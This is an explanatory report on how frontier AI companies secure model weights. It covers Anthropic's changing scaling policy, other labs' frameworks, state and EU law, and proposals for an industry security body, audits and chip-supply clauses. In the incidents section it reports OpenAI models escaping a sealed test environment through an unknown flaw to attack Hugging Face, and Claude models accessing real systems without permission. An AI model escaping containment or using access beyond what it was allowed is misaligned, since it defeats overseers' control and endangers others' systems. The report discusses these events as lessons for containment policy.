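Anthropic widened the exclusion for insiders on 14 May 2025, eight days before it first applied ASL-3 to a model. Until then it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. It argued that catastrophic misuse would require many people to have a model without safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through theft. It also argued that few employees could steal the weights. But a single employee who posted the weights online would give everyone a model without safeguards. The timing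 also shows a weakness of self-written standards, since a company can narrow its standard just before having to meet it, while a bank can't narrow SWIFT's controls.

### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures that kept the risk acceptable. It would pause if it could not put those measures in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. It can still choose to pause, and says it would strongly consider doing so.

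The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), says this is because the danger to society depends on every developer. If one paused development to improve its protections while the others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

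Anthropic recommends a security standard for the industry that it does not itself promise to meet. It recommends that any company with a model that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new biological weapon have security roughly in line with SL4, but its own plan for such a model promises only that protections will be at least as strong as ASL-3. For models that could automate AI research, it again recommends roughly SL4. Its own plan for that case includes ambitious security research and complete logs of critical AI development work, but no security level.

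This is the same problem the airlines face, where screening is worth paying for only if the other airline screens too. A company's admission that it might break a promise under competitive pressure also has some merit, but such a promise can still be useful. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of these policies in 2023 and now works at Anthropic, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one original goal was to make developers work urgently on protections. That did not require ironclad commitments, only that falling short would be embarrassing. No particular company is embarrassed when the industry falls short of a recommendation addressed to all of it. Anthropic has partly replaced the pressure with a public list of security and safety goals, and grades itself on them.

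### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic also made three promises that depend on its competitors. Two of them apply only to what it calls "highly capable" models, which could replace its own research staff or speed up AI progress dramatically:

| What Anthropic must believe | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and no competitor soon will | Delay its own work until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
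| Every competitor that has or will soon have a highly capable model can make that argument | Match or exceed their protections, delaying its own work if necessary |
| One competitor has a much better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The second promise comes closest to a mutual agreement on security. It applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence about all of those competitors, and Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to judge. A single competitor that keeps its security secret could therefore release Anthropic from the promise, even if that competitor's security was excellent. Developers could supply the missing evidence by showing one another independently assessed attestations.

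Anthropic also expects a credible industry-wide regime to reduce the security each company needs, because developers bound by it would no longer have to guard against one another stealing their model weights. The regime would not reduce the threat from states, criminals or developers outside it.

SWIFT's approach would still fit Anthropic's policy poorly in one respect. Anthropic no longer sets a list of controls for future models because it found such lists "overly rigid". Instead, it wants developers to argue that particular attackers could not cause a catastrophe. An argument can cover a threat that nobody foresaw when the rules were written, but two arguments are much harder to compare than two completed lists. Anthropic warns that developers may disagree about what a good argument is.

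### Who checks Anthropic's account

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report that covers, among other things, its security measures and how well they work. It can redact sensitive details but must say that it has done so. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) highlights the report's disclosure that the company's after-the-fact monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* says the August report corrected an earlier one.

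Outsiders can learn far more from these reports than they can about any bank's SWIFT attestation. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed how much Anthropic had voluntarily revealed, on the assumption that it was not leaving out the worst, but readers have no way to test that assumption.

Anthropic must get an outside review only when a report covers a model above its automated-research threshold and is too heavily redacted for readers to assess its conclusions. A trust that helps oversee the company can also ask for one. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish their disagreements. The policy requires them to have expertise in testing models for dangerous capabilities, but not in computer security, and it gives them the report and answers to their questions rather than access to Anthropic's systems. They could notice a weak argument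 about who can copy the weights, but might miss a false statement. A separate outside review checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its own procedures.

At least 200 employees see the complete risk report. They can report violations anonymously, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. Their reports could be a better safeguard than the outside reviews, since employees know which controls are missing, as MORSECORP's head of security did.

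### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

**OpenAI**'s April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* divides dangerous capabilities into "High" and "Critical". OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with High capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model with Critical capability needs safeguards while OpenAI is still developing it. According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a High rating for biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement triggers security controls, but OpenAI had not worked out its response to Critical capabilities.

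That gap began to matter in August 2026, when OpenAI determined that a forthcoming system, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework. OpenAI said it was monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including during training, and would give outside testers a list of recommended security controls. An internal group of leaders advises on safeguards, but management can reject its advice. A board committee oversees those decisions.

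**Google DeepMind** ties its commitments to RAND's scale. In April 2026 it published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which raised the standard to "Security Level 2+" for models that people could misuse. This level is RAND's SL2 plus protection against insiders and well-resourced attackers without state backing, according to Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. In the previous version, Google DeepMind reserved SL4 for models that could fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, and said that security recommendations would work only if the whole industry adopted them, as iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reports. Google's actual security may well be better than SL2+. The framework gives outsiders a clearer target than OpenAI's, but Frontier Risk notes that it still relies on Google's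 own judgement, with little outside accountability.

**Meta** publishes many of its models' weights, which limits what it has to protect. In the first version of its framework, from 2025, it promised to protect a model with critical, unmitigated risks from theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable, which left Meta to decide what was practicable. Under the second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta would still apply set measures when a model reaches a critical threshold and Meta can't reduce the risk.

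In August 2026 Meta released an open model and promised to publish the weights of a more powerful one, Muse Spark 1.2, within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Securing a model's weights matters only until they are published. In its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta had judged an earlier Muse Spark safe enough to release in its own app, partly because of layered safeguards. That judgement would not automatically apply to published weights, since anyone who downloads them can remove some of the safeguards.

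**xAI**, which makes Grok, claimed in its August 2025 framework that its security was enough to stop a motivated attacker without state backing from stealing the model. This claim roughly matches SL3, but xAI published no evidence that would let an outsider test it. xAI (2025) also listed third-party review among its ways of dealing with risk.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, compares the companies in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The index gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and xAI a failing one, and moved Meta from sixth place to fourth. The grades cover safety in general, so they are only weak evidence about which company best protects its model weights.

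### What the law adds

Three sets of rules apply, or will apply, to some or all of these companies. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which has a chapter on safety and security.

| | Duty to publish | Duty to meet a stated level | Independent check |
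|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | How the company protects unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders | None, but it must follow what it published | None required; it must describe how it uses outside reviewers |
| RAISE Act | A similar framework | None, but it must follow what it published | None required |
| EU code | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce risk; the regulator gets the full version | The company names the attackers it means to stop and uses the listed measures or equivalents | Outside security reviews where necessary; the regulator can demand information and test models |

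SB 53 lets the state enforce companies' voluntary promises. It applies in full to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train very large models. Its definition of catastrophic risk, which xAI (2025) quotes in its December 2025 framework, includes danger from how a developer stores a model. A company that misstates its compliance with its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law may discourage ambitious promises, because a company that promises less has fewer commitments it could break.

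The EU code came closer to setting a level. A draft required at least SL3, but the final text left each company to name the attackers it would protect against. Two sample policies that METR wrote for developers show the change. One version requires "at least RAND SL3 security goals", while the August 2025 version, which METR says draws mainly on the EU code, asks for robust security designed to protect against threat actors (*Safety and Security Framework*, 2025). The code does require companies to consider both insiders and outside attackers without state backing, so a company following it could not plan only for amateurs.

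Signing the code is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. The AI Act requires every provider of the most capable models to ensure "adequate" cybersecurity, whether or not it signed. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is higher.

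Whether a false attestation pays depends heavily on the size of the penalty. Suppose a developer with yearly revenue of $50 billion could save $20 million by claiming controls it lacked, and had a one in ten chance of being caught. California's maximum fine for one violation would add an expected cost of $100,000, while the EU's maximum would add $150 million, so only the EU fine would outweigh the savings by itself. Actual fines could be far lower than the maximum, and the harm to the company's reputation could be much greater than either fine.

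The laws also differ on what a company must report after a theft. Under SB 53, unauthorised access to weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a government could copy a model for its own use without triggering a report. The EU code requires signatories to notify the regulator within five days of serious cybersecurity breaches, explicitly including the removal of weights.

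The rules have already changed what companies publish. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) introduced a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices match the California law and the EU code and includes a section on security. xAI (2026) used the EU code's terms in its June framework.

### The Frontier Model Forum and customers' audits

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum has published guidance on basic security practices, and in March 2025 it announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This sharing resembles SWIFT's warnings to banks about attackers' methods.

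Forum members do not have to adopt particular security controls. The Forum has no equivalent of SWIFT's yearly attestation or INPO's inspections, and a member that ignored its security guidance would face no penalty. The Forum can spread good practice among companies that want to adopt it, but it can't give members reliable evidence about each other's security.

Before giving a developer their data, business customers often ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm tests controls the developer has described, or certification under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing security risks. These checks can catch ordinary failures, such as accounts that stay open after employees leave. But the developer largely decides which systems are checked, and the checks focus on protecting customers' information and keeping the service running. The auditors don't try to bribe an employee,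 tamper with hardware or attack the weights through a flaw nobody else knows about, so a developer could pass every year and still be unable to stop a state from stealing its weights.

### How secure the companies are

In the latest public estimate, the *Financial Times* reported on 4 December 2026 that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at that level.

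According to Faisal, Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. The criticism is fair because an outsider could miss controls that the company keeps secret, but an outsider could also miss gaps. Neither the reviewers' evidence nor Anthropic's is public, so the exact level remains uncertain.

The broader conclusion, that frontier companies could not stop a determined state, is better supported. *Closing the AI Security Gap* had already put these companies at roughly SL3. Anthropic excluded sophisticated state attacks from the scope of its own report and added that no frontier developer could defend against them. Its objection is therefore about whether it has reached SL3, not whether it could stop a determined state.

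In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Mehta (2026) reports Rosen's view that better security would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more strictly and restricting employees' access. Those steps could slow the companies' research. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

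### What went wrong in 2025 and 2026

The known incidents mostly concern other parts of the companies' security, and none is a confirmed theft of a frontier developer's weights.

In the cases that attracted the most attention, the developers' own models gained unauthorized access to computer systems. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, disclosed an automated attack on its systems. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #78*, OpenAI revealed days later that its models had carried out the attack. The models had used a previously unknown flaw to escape a sealed test environment. Anthropic then found three incidents in which Claude models had accessed real computer systems without permission, because an outside tester had mistakenly left its test environment connected to the internet.

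Controls that stop weights from leaving a company's network can also help contain a running model. Blocking outgoing traffic at several independent points might have stopped the OpenAI models, although they had already got past one barrier. In Anthropic's case, it would have helped only if the firm testing its model had applied the same controls, which a scheme covering only developers would not have required.

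In another case, Anthropic confirmed after a tip in April 2026 that a few workers at data-labelling contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key to its models, including Mythos Preview. The Next Web reports that the route stayed open for several weeks, and that Mythos Preview was available through it for about two of them, without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. Better control of contractors' access would have made a difference, but stronger protection for the model's weights would not, because the workers could use the model but did not take its weights.

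In September three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI using Anthropic's Claude, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). The break-in doesn't show that they could have stolen a model. But a company aiming for SL3 should be able to keep out a team of three, and AI models are making such teams more capable.

Insiders have stolen other secrets. In January 2026 a US jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres to benefit Chinese companies. He had uploaded the files to a personal account in 2022 and 2023. Stricter limits on employees' access and on outgoing data, which also protect weights, could have stopped him or caught him earlier.

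Large-scale copying through model outputs is harder to prevent. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is an average of about 670 per account, which could look like the activity of an ordinary business customer. The US agencies' warning in September, reported by eSecurity Planet, covered six companies. Even perfect security for the weights would not have stopped these companies, because they were learning from answers that the developers sell. Nor would it have stopped the criminals in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), who misused Claude without needing to steal it. The defences against both groups are identity checks, limits on use and monitoring for suspicious patterns across accounts.

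The lack of a confirmed theft of model weights is only modestly reassuring, because a state that had copied a model would have strong reason to keep quiet, and the developer might not notice the theft.

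## Proposals for an AI industry security body

Frontier developers still write their own security promises, and no body requires them all to meet the same list of controls. In October 2025, Mitch and colleagues at RAND outlined an industry organisation that would impose such a requirement, along with three alternatives. In 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic and a group of auditing researchers made their own proposals. All of these proposals would lead to closer examination of AI companies, but under some of them the examination would focus mainly on what a model can do and little on whether someone could steal it.

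### RAND's standards organisation

Mitch and colleagues call their industry body the Frontier AI Security Standards Organization (FASSO). Developers would create it themselves and share its committees with outside security experts. Government officials could attend but not vote. Four groups would run it:

- The **Standards Setting Committee** writes the controls and updates them.
- The **Compliance and Certification Committee** reads audit results and decides who passes.
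- The **Dispute Resolution Body**, a neutral panel, settles disagreements between developers and auditors.
- The **Credentialing Committee** approves the auditors and reviews their work.

Membership would be voluntary, but a developer that joined would have to accept the organisation's rules and decisions. It would register a model and submit a self-assessment with its security documents. If these looked complete and met the basic requirements, an outside auditor would check them against the developer's systems. The certification committee would then make its decision, and a public registry would show the result. The developer would have to report any later security incident or major change to the model, either of which could lead to another audit.

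If Larkspur falls short, it must follow a corrective action plan with a deadline, and the committee can send auditors back to check. If it still does not fix the problem, FASSO can suspend or withdraw its certification and publish a summary of the violations.

This is stricter than SWIFT's scheme because an outsider always does the audit, whereas a bank can use its own staff, and because anyone can read the registry without the member's consent. But the registry would show only whether a model had passed, so a rival deciding whether Larkspur's security justified spending more on its own security would learn less than a bank does from a full SWIFT attestation.

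The outline also does not set a minimum security level, so members could agree on controls that stop only ordinary criminals. It does not say whether members must register models they use only internally, which may be their most capable.

### RAND's three alternatives

The strictest alternative is a **government mandate**. Congress would give an institute in the Department of Commerce power over developers, whose duties would depend on how much computation they used to train a model. In RAND's example, developers that used more than 10^26 operations would have to show that they could keep out state hackers. Inspectors would visit them, and government hackers would test their defences. The institute could fine a developer or halt its training runs.

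Under **authorisation for federal use**, a developer would have to pass an outside assessment before government agencies could use its models. The required security would rise with the sensitivity of the data. For secret and top secret data, RAND suggests SL5, a level that it had judged unachievable a year earlier.

The third alternative is **self-regulation with government help**. Developers would choose their own controls, and the government would share intelligence, help write standards and give developers access to its hackers and staff-vetting programmes.

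| Option | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government mandate | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry body (FASSO) | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

### Why the industry body scores medium-low

Mitch and colleagues rate FASSO poorly mainly because developers could refuse to join. If the controls were demanding, some developers would stay out, so the organisation would be tempted to keep them lenient. Its main penalty would be bad publicity, and fear of it could also deter developers from joining.

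Customers might not add much pressure. A bank can lose money through a careless counterparty, but a business that pays to use Larkspur's model loses little if a thief copies the weights. The business is more likely to ask how Larkspur protects customer data.

FASSO would lack penalties like those RAND gives as examples for the government mandate. Under that mandate, a critical violation would cost a developer at least $10 million, plus perhaps $5 million for each day it continued. The developer in the earlier example, with yearly revenue of $50 billion, could save $20 million by claiming controls it lacked. If the violation took 30 days to fix, the penalty would be $160 million, so lying would save it money on average only if the chance of being caught were below one in eight.

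FASSO could not impose that fine, but a developer that lost its certificate could lose as much money if customers who provide 0.3% of its revenue left. A few large buyers that insisted on certification could therefore make the threat of losing it credible. Government agencies are the obvious buyers to do this, so RAND's federal option could strengthen its industry option.

Mitch and colleagues also argue that industry bodies have needed powers authorised by government, and cite electricity and payment cards. Electricity supports the point, since NERC could not punish utilities until Congress let it. Payment cards are a weaker example because the card brands enforce their standard through private contracts. They can do this because they control card payments, which shops can't easily do without. FASSO would have no comparable leverage unless chip and cloud suppliers backed it.

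The ratings may understate some advantages of the industry option. Developers know their own systems and might find controls that are cheaper and work better. They might also take rules more seriously if they had helped to write them. Evidence from payment cards is mixed on this last point, because the industry wrote its own standard and most of the companies Verizon studied still let some controls lapse.

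### What RAND's evidence can support

The ratings are judgements, because nobody has tried any of the four options on frontier developers. Mitch and colleagues based them on case studies of US security regimes, reviews of existing research and 17 interviews with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. They say they studied seven regimes but list eight, which cover chemical plants, electricity, nuclear power, classified work, defence contracts, government cloud services, health records and payment cards.

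The case studies give good reason to distrust unchecked self-attestation, but they provide much less evidence about how well the regimes improve security. Mitch and colleagues could not say which regimes produce the best results because so little public data exists on how secure the regulated companies are. They also caution that some features of these regimes were political compromises, so a new scheme should not simply copy them.

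Of the study's cases, only payment cards had a purely industry-led regime, and electricity had a mixed one. The study focused on the United States, so it did not cover SWIFT. Its nuclear case covered the federal regulator but not INPO, which is probably the best precedent for a strong industry body, though INPO was backed by a regulator.

The interviews add little evidence on whether FASSO would attract members. They took place from January to March 2025 and mainly covered which protections developers found hardest and how the government could help. Few interviewees worked at AI companies at the time, and some federal officials were reluctant to take part during the change of administration.

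### A brokerage regulator for AI

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private, industry-funded organisation that polices brokerage firms under the supervision of a federal agency. Hassabis suggests in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that AI companies provide most of the new body's funding and that independent experts and representatives of open-source AI sit on its board.

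The body would use scores on a set of benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models. At first, developers would voluntarily submit those models for testing up to 30 days before release. Federal agencies and national laboratories would help test for hacking, biological threats and other dangers. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States.

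Hassabis's proposal gives little attention to weight security. The body would encourage practices such as strong internal cybersecurity and the vetting of key staff, but a developer could still pass every test with poorly guarded weights. A review shortly before release would also come late, because a thief can take a model as soon as it is trained, and the developer may use it internally for months or never release it. If the body needed copies of the weights for its tests, it would become another target.

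The comparison with FINRA also makes the first stage of the plan look stronger than it is. US law requires most firms that trade securities for the public to join FINRA, so expulsion can end a firm's business. Hassabis's body would not have that power over developers until testing became compulsory.

Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that Hassabis wanted the body he proposed to be running before the end of the year. Three days after he published the plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on FINRA, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

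### Auditors with different levels of certainty

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed that independent auditors get access to developers' confidential information and publish conclusions that outsiders could rely on. The auditors would examine the whole company, including its unreleased models, and model theft is one of the risks they would assess.

The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence to place in an audit, whereas RAND's security levels describe how capable an attacker the company can withstand. An auditor could have very strong evidence that a developer was only at SL2, or weak evidence that it was at SL4, so a security scheme would have to specify both an assurance level and a security level.

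At the lower assurance levels (AALs), auditors depend more on what the company tells them. AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for all frontier developers. AAL-2 gives auditors more confidential information and a view of the whole company, and the leading developers should reach it soon. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, so for now even a good audit could miss deliberate deception.

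Several of its other proposals address problems seen with payment cards and web certificates. An audit's conclusions would lapse when the facts behind them changed, so a company could not rely on an old certificate after altering its systems. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. A non-profit "auditor of auditors", with government-approved standards, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

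That overseer would discipline auditors but not developers. A developer with a bad audit would face pressure from investors, insurers and government buyers, and the paper recommends that governments include audits in their purchasing rules. Auditors would judge each company against its own policies as well as the law and industry practice, so companies could still promise different things. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and could benefit from more demand for audits.

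### Amodei's outline of a law

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants the government to have the final say. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, sets out five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators based inside companies, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and control over the pace of the whole industry.

*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes a proposal under which government agencies, or testers they license, would examine each frontier model. If the risk was unacceptable, the government could stop a company from training the model, using it internally or releasing it. Unlike the Hassabis plan, this would cover unreleased models.

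Amodei raises weight security separately from the five elements, as part of keeping ahead of China, alongside export controls on chips. The inside evaluators could still examine it, because they would have roughly the access of an employee and would review the company's risk controls. They might notice, for example, that too many people could copy a model. But each evaluator would also be a potential insider threat, so the company would have to vet and monitor them too.

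Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training its next model from November to January, partly to improve the security of its weights. Anthropic said no incident had prompted the delay. A company can evidently delay training for security without a binding promise, but Anthropic's rivals had no duty to do the same.

| Proposal | Who sets the rules | Who checks | What happens on failure | Weight security |
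|---|---|---|---|---|
| FASSO, by Mitch and colleagues | Developers and security experts | Auditors the body approves | Corrective plan, then decertification and publicity | Central |
| Standards body, by Hassabis | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | The body, with federal agencies and laboratories | No penalty at first; later, no US release | Encouraged only |
| Auditing, by Brundage and colleagues | Company policies, the law and industry practice | Independent auditors | A bad report and pressure from buyers and insurers | One of four risk areas |
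| Legislation, by Amodei | Congress and a regulator | Agencies, licensed testers and inside evaluators | Government can block release, training or internal use | Outside the five elements |

The proposals with the strongest penalties therefore give the least attention to securing model weights. A legislator could combine strong penalties with weight security by making a security audit a condition of permission to train or release a model.

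### When rivals may agree on security

An organisation like FASSO would bring competitors together to agree on expensive rules and penalise companies that broke them. US antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain competition. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, almost automatically, but they judge most technical standards under the "rule of reason", weighing whether an agreement harms competition more than it helps.

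A rule requiring every member to use hardware keys and limit outgoing data would probably pass that test, because members could still compete on price and model quality. A rule that nobody may release a model before reaching SL4 is riskier, since it limits what customers can buy. Members would also need to avoid exchanging prices or release plans while comparing their security.

An agreement among competitors can violate antitrust law even if its purpose is to improve safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because an agreement can't be justified by the claim that competition itself is harmful. A court could reject a similar defense from AI companies that agreed to compete less and argued that competition had forced them to neglect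 security. They would be safer defending a standard by arguing that it helped buyers judge a developer's security.

Expelling a member carries more legal risk as membership becomes more valuable. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a buying cooperative's expulsion of a dealer was not automatically illegal unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something its competitors needed. FASSO could probably withdraw a certificate from a developer that had failed a fair test, because the developer could keep operating without it.

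The risk would be greater if suppliers acted together on the result. In *Radiant Burners* (1961), a heater manufacturer alleged that a trade association had denied it a seal of approval after biased tests, and that gas companies then refused to supply gas for its burners. The Supreme Court allowed the case to go ahead. Refusing compute to developers without a certificate is the penalty most likely to make an industry scheme effective, but it is also the most likely to end up in court, because cloud companies that agreed to do so could face a similar claim.

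Companies could also use control of the committee that writes the standard to shut out competitors. In *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, had packed a standards meeting with new members to vote down a plastic alternative. The Supreme Court refused them immunity from antitrust claims. FASSO could reduce this risk by giving independent experts a majority on the committee, publishing the reasons for its decisions and letting non-members take the test. It would also need to hear appeals from developers it excluded.

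### The 2026 lawsuit and the request for an exemption

The question became urgent in September, when Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors.

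The alleged agreement concerns the pace of development, not security controls. Competitors may publicly support the same policy or ask the government for the same law without having agreed to restrain themselves. The lawsuit could still make companies' lawyers wary of joint security work, particularly if a standard would delay releases.

AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, which the Trump administration described as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and relief from antitrust law. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse.

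The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November, collects antitrust experts' answers on whether rivals needed special protection to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the authorities. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Department of Justice tells companies whether it expects to challenge a plan they describe. One expert thought a standard-setting organisation could deal with safety under existing law. Another warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that harm competition.

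The experts were discussing joint limits on releases, which are a harder case than security controls. If those limits need guidance but no exemption, a list of controls should not need an exemption either. FASSO's founders could ask for a review letter before adopting their first standard. Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, likewise argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes allow more joint safety work than the debate suggests.

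Others want firmer protection from antitrust law. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a bill to keep that law from deterring legitimate joint work on AI security. *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that state governments can already authorise such cooperation. Courts generally require the state to actively supervise the arrangement, so it would need officials able to judge the standards.

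### The case against self-regulation

Amodei, whose own company would be subject to the rules, wrote that the public should not rely on self-regulation by big technology companies as "a complete solution". He argued that a single defector could endanger everyone, however well the other developers behaved. A voluntary body is most likely to attract companies that already take security seriously, as MANRS may have done.

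Partial membership would still help. In the earlier illustration of five developers, the risk of a theft fell by more than half when only four improved their security. That is a good reason to start before every developer agrees, even if the law eventually has to compel the fifth.

Critics also object to who would be in charge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself, and observes that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow. The leading developers could write lenient rules for themselves, or expensive ones that keep out smaller rivals. Exempting companies without frontier models, as Hassabis proposes, would remove much of the danger to smaller rivals. Lenient rules are harder to prevent, because a government regulator would also need the companies' technical advice, although it could reject that advice.

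### The case against a government mandate

RAND's own cases show how a government scheme can deteriorate. The department overseeing security at chemical plants had not updated its cybersecurity guidance in more than a decade, and its legal authority to enforce the rules expired in 2023. The office that protects health records lost 30% of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while breaches and complaints rose. Delays in approving cloud services led some federal agencies to use unapproved ones. AI companies face attackers whose methods change quickly, so security rules that aren't kept up to date could soon be useless.

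Frontier AI would be easier to oversee in one respect, because the health rules cover more than a million organisations, whereas the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts roughly five frontier developers. But the regulator would still need enough staff. The institute reviewed a plan for compulsory government testing that would let developers release a model if the testers missed their deadline, and it pointed out that such a requirement is only as strong as the agency's capacity to keep up.

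The other main objection is that strict rules would slow American companies while Chinese rivals carried on. This is a serious argument against limits on what companies may develop, but a weaker one against rules on weight security, since a rival that can steal a model gains from the American company's speed. Tight access controls do slow research, however, and a regulator that demanded SL5 everywhere could heavily burden companies to protect models that do not need it.

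Congress may not pass a mandate soon. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton he expected the administration to veto any regulation they passed. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan was more hopeful that some Republicans would cooperate.

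In the meantime, an industry body could write controls that Congress might later make compulsory. But companies might then cite the voluntary scheme as proof that no law was needed. An independent review, scheduled in advance and with published figures on which companies had joined and which had passed, would make that claim easier to test.

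## Chip and cloud suppliers as enforcers, and the security of compute

SWIFT could impose its controls because banks needed its network. AI developers don't share a network like that, but they all need advanced chips, and many rent them from cloud companies. Those suppliers could refuse to serve a developer with poor security, much as browser makers reject certificates from authorities that break the browser makers' rules. The US government already makes chip suppliers check who will use their products, but it has rarely made them check how well those users protect model weights.

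### A security clause in a supply contract

Suppose a frontier developer called Larkspur wants to rent 50,000 chips from a company called Northgate Cloud. Northgate could put these terms in the contract:

- Larkspur must pass an independent assessment against a published list of controls before it gets the chips.
- It must renew the assessment every year and report serious security incidents within 72 hours.
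- If it falls short, Northgate can withhold further chips until it closes the gaps.
- If it misses the deadline for closing them, Northgate can end the contract.

Withholding further chips is a more believable threat than switching off chips already in use. Switching them off would also cut off Larkspur's customers, so Northgate would probably hesitate, as Visa did with Heartland. But a developer racing its rivals always needs more computing power, so delaying new chips would hurt it without interrupting anyone's service.

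A chip maker has less power over a buyer after the sale, because the buyer can keep using the chips. The maker can still refuse to sell that buyer the next generation. It can also require cloud companies to put the same security clause in their own contracts, as the US Defense Department requires contractors to do with their subcontractors.

### How concentrated supply is

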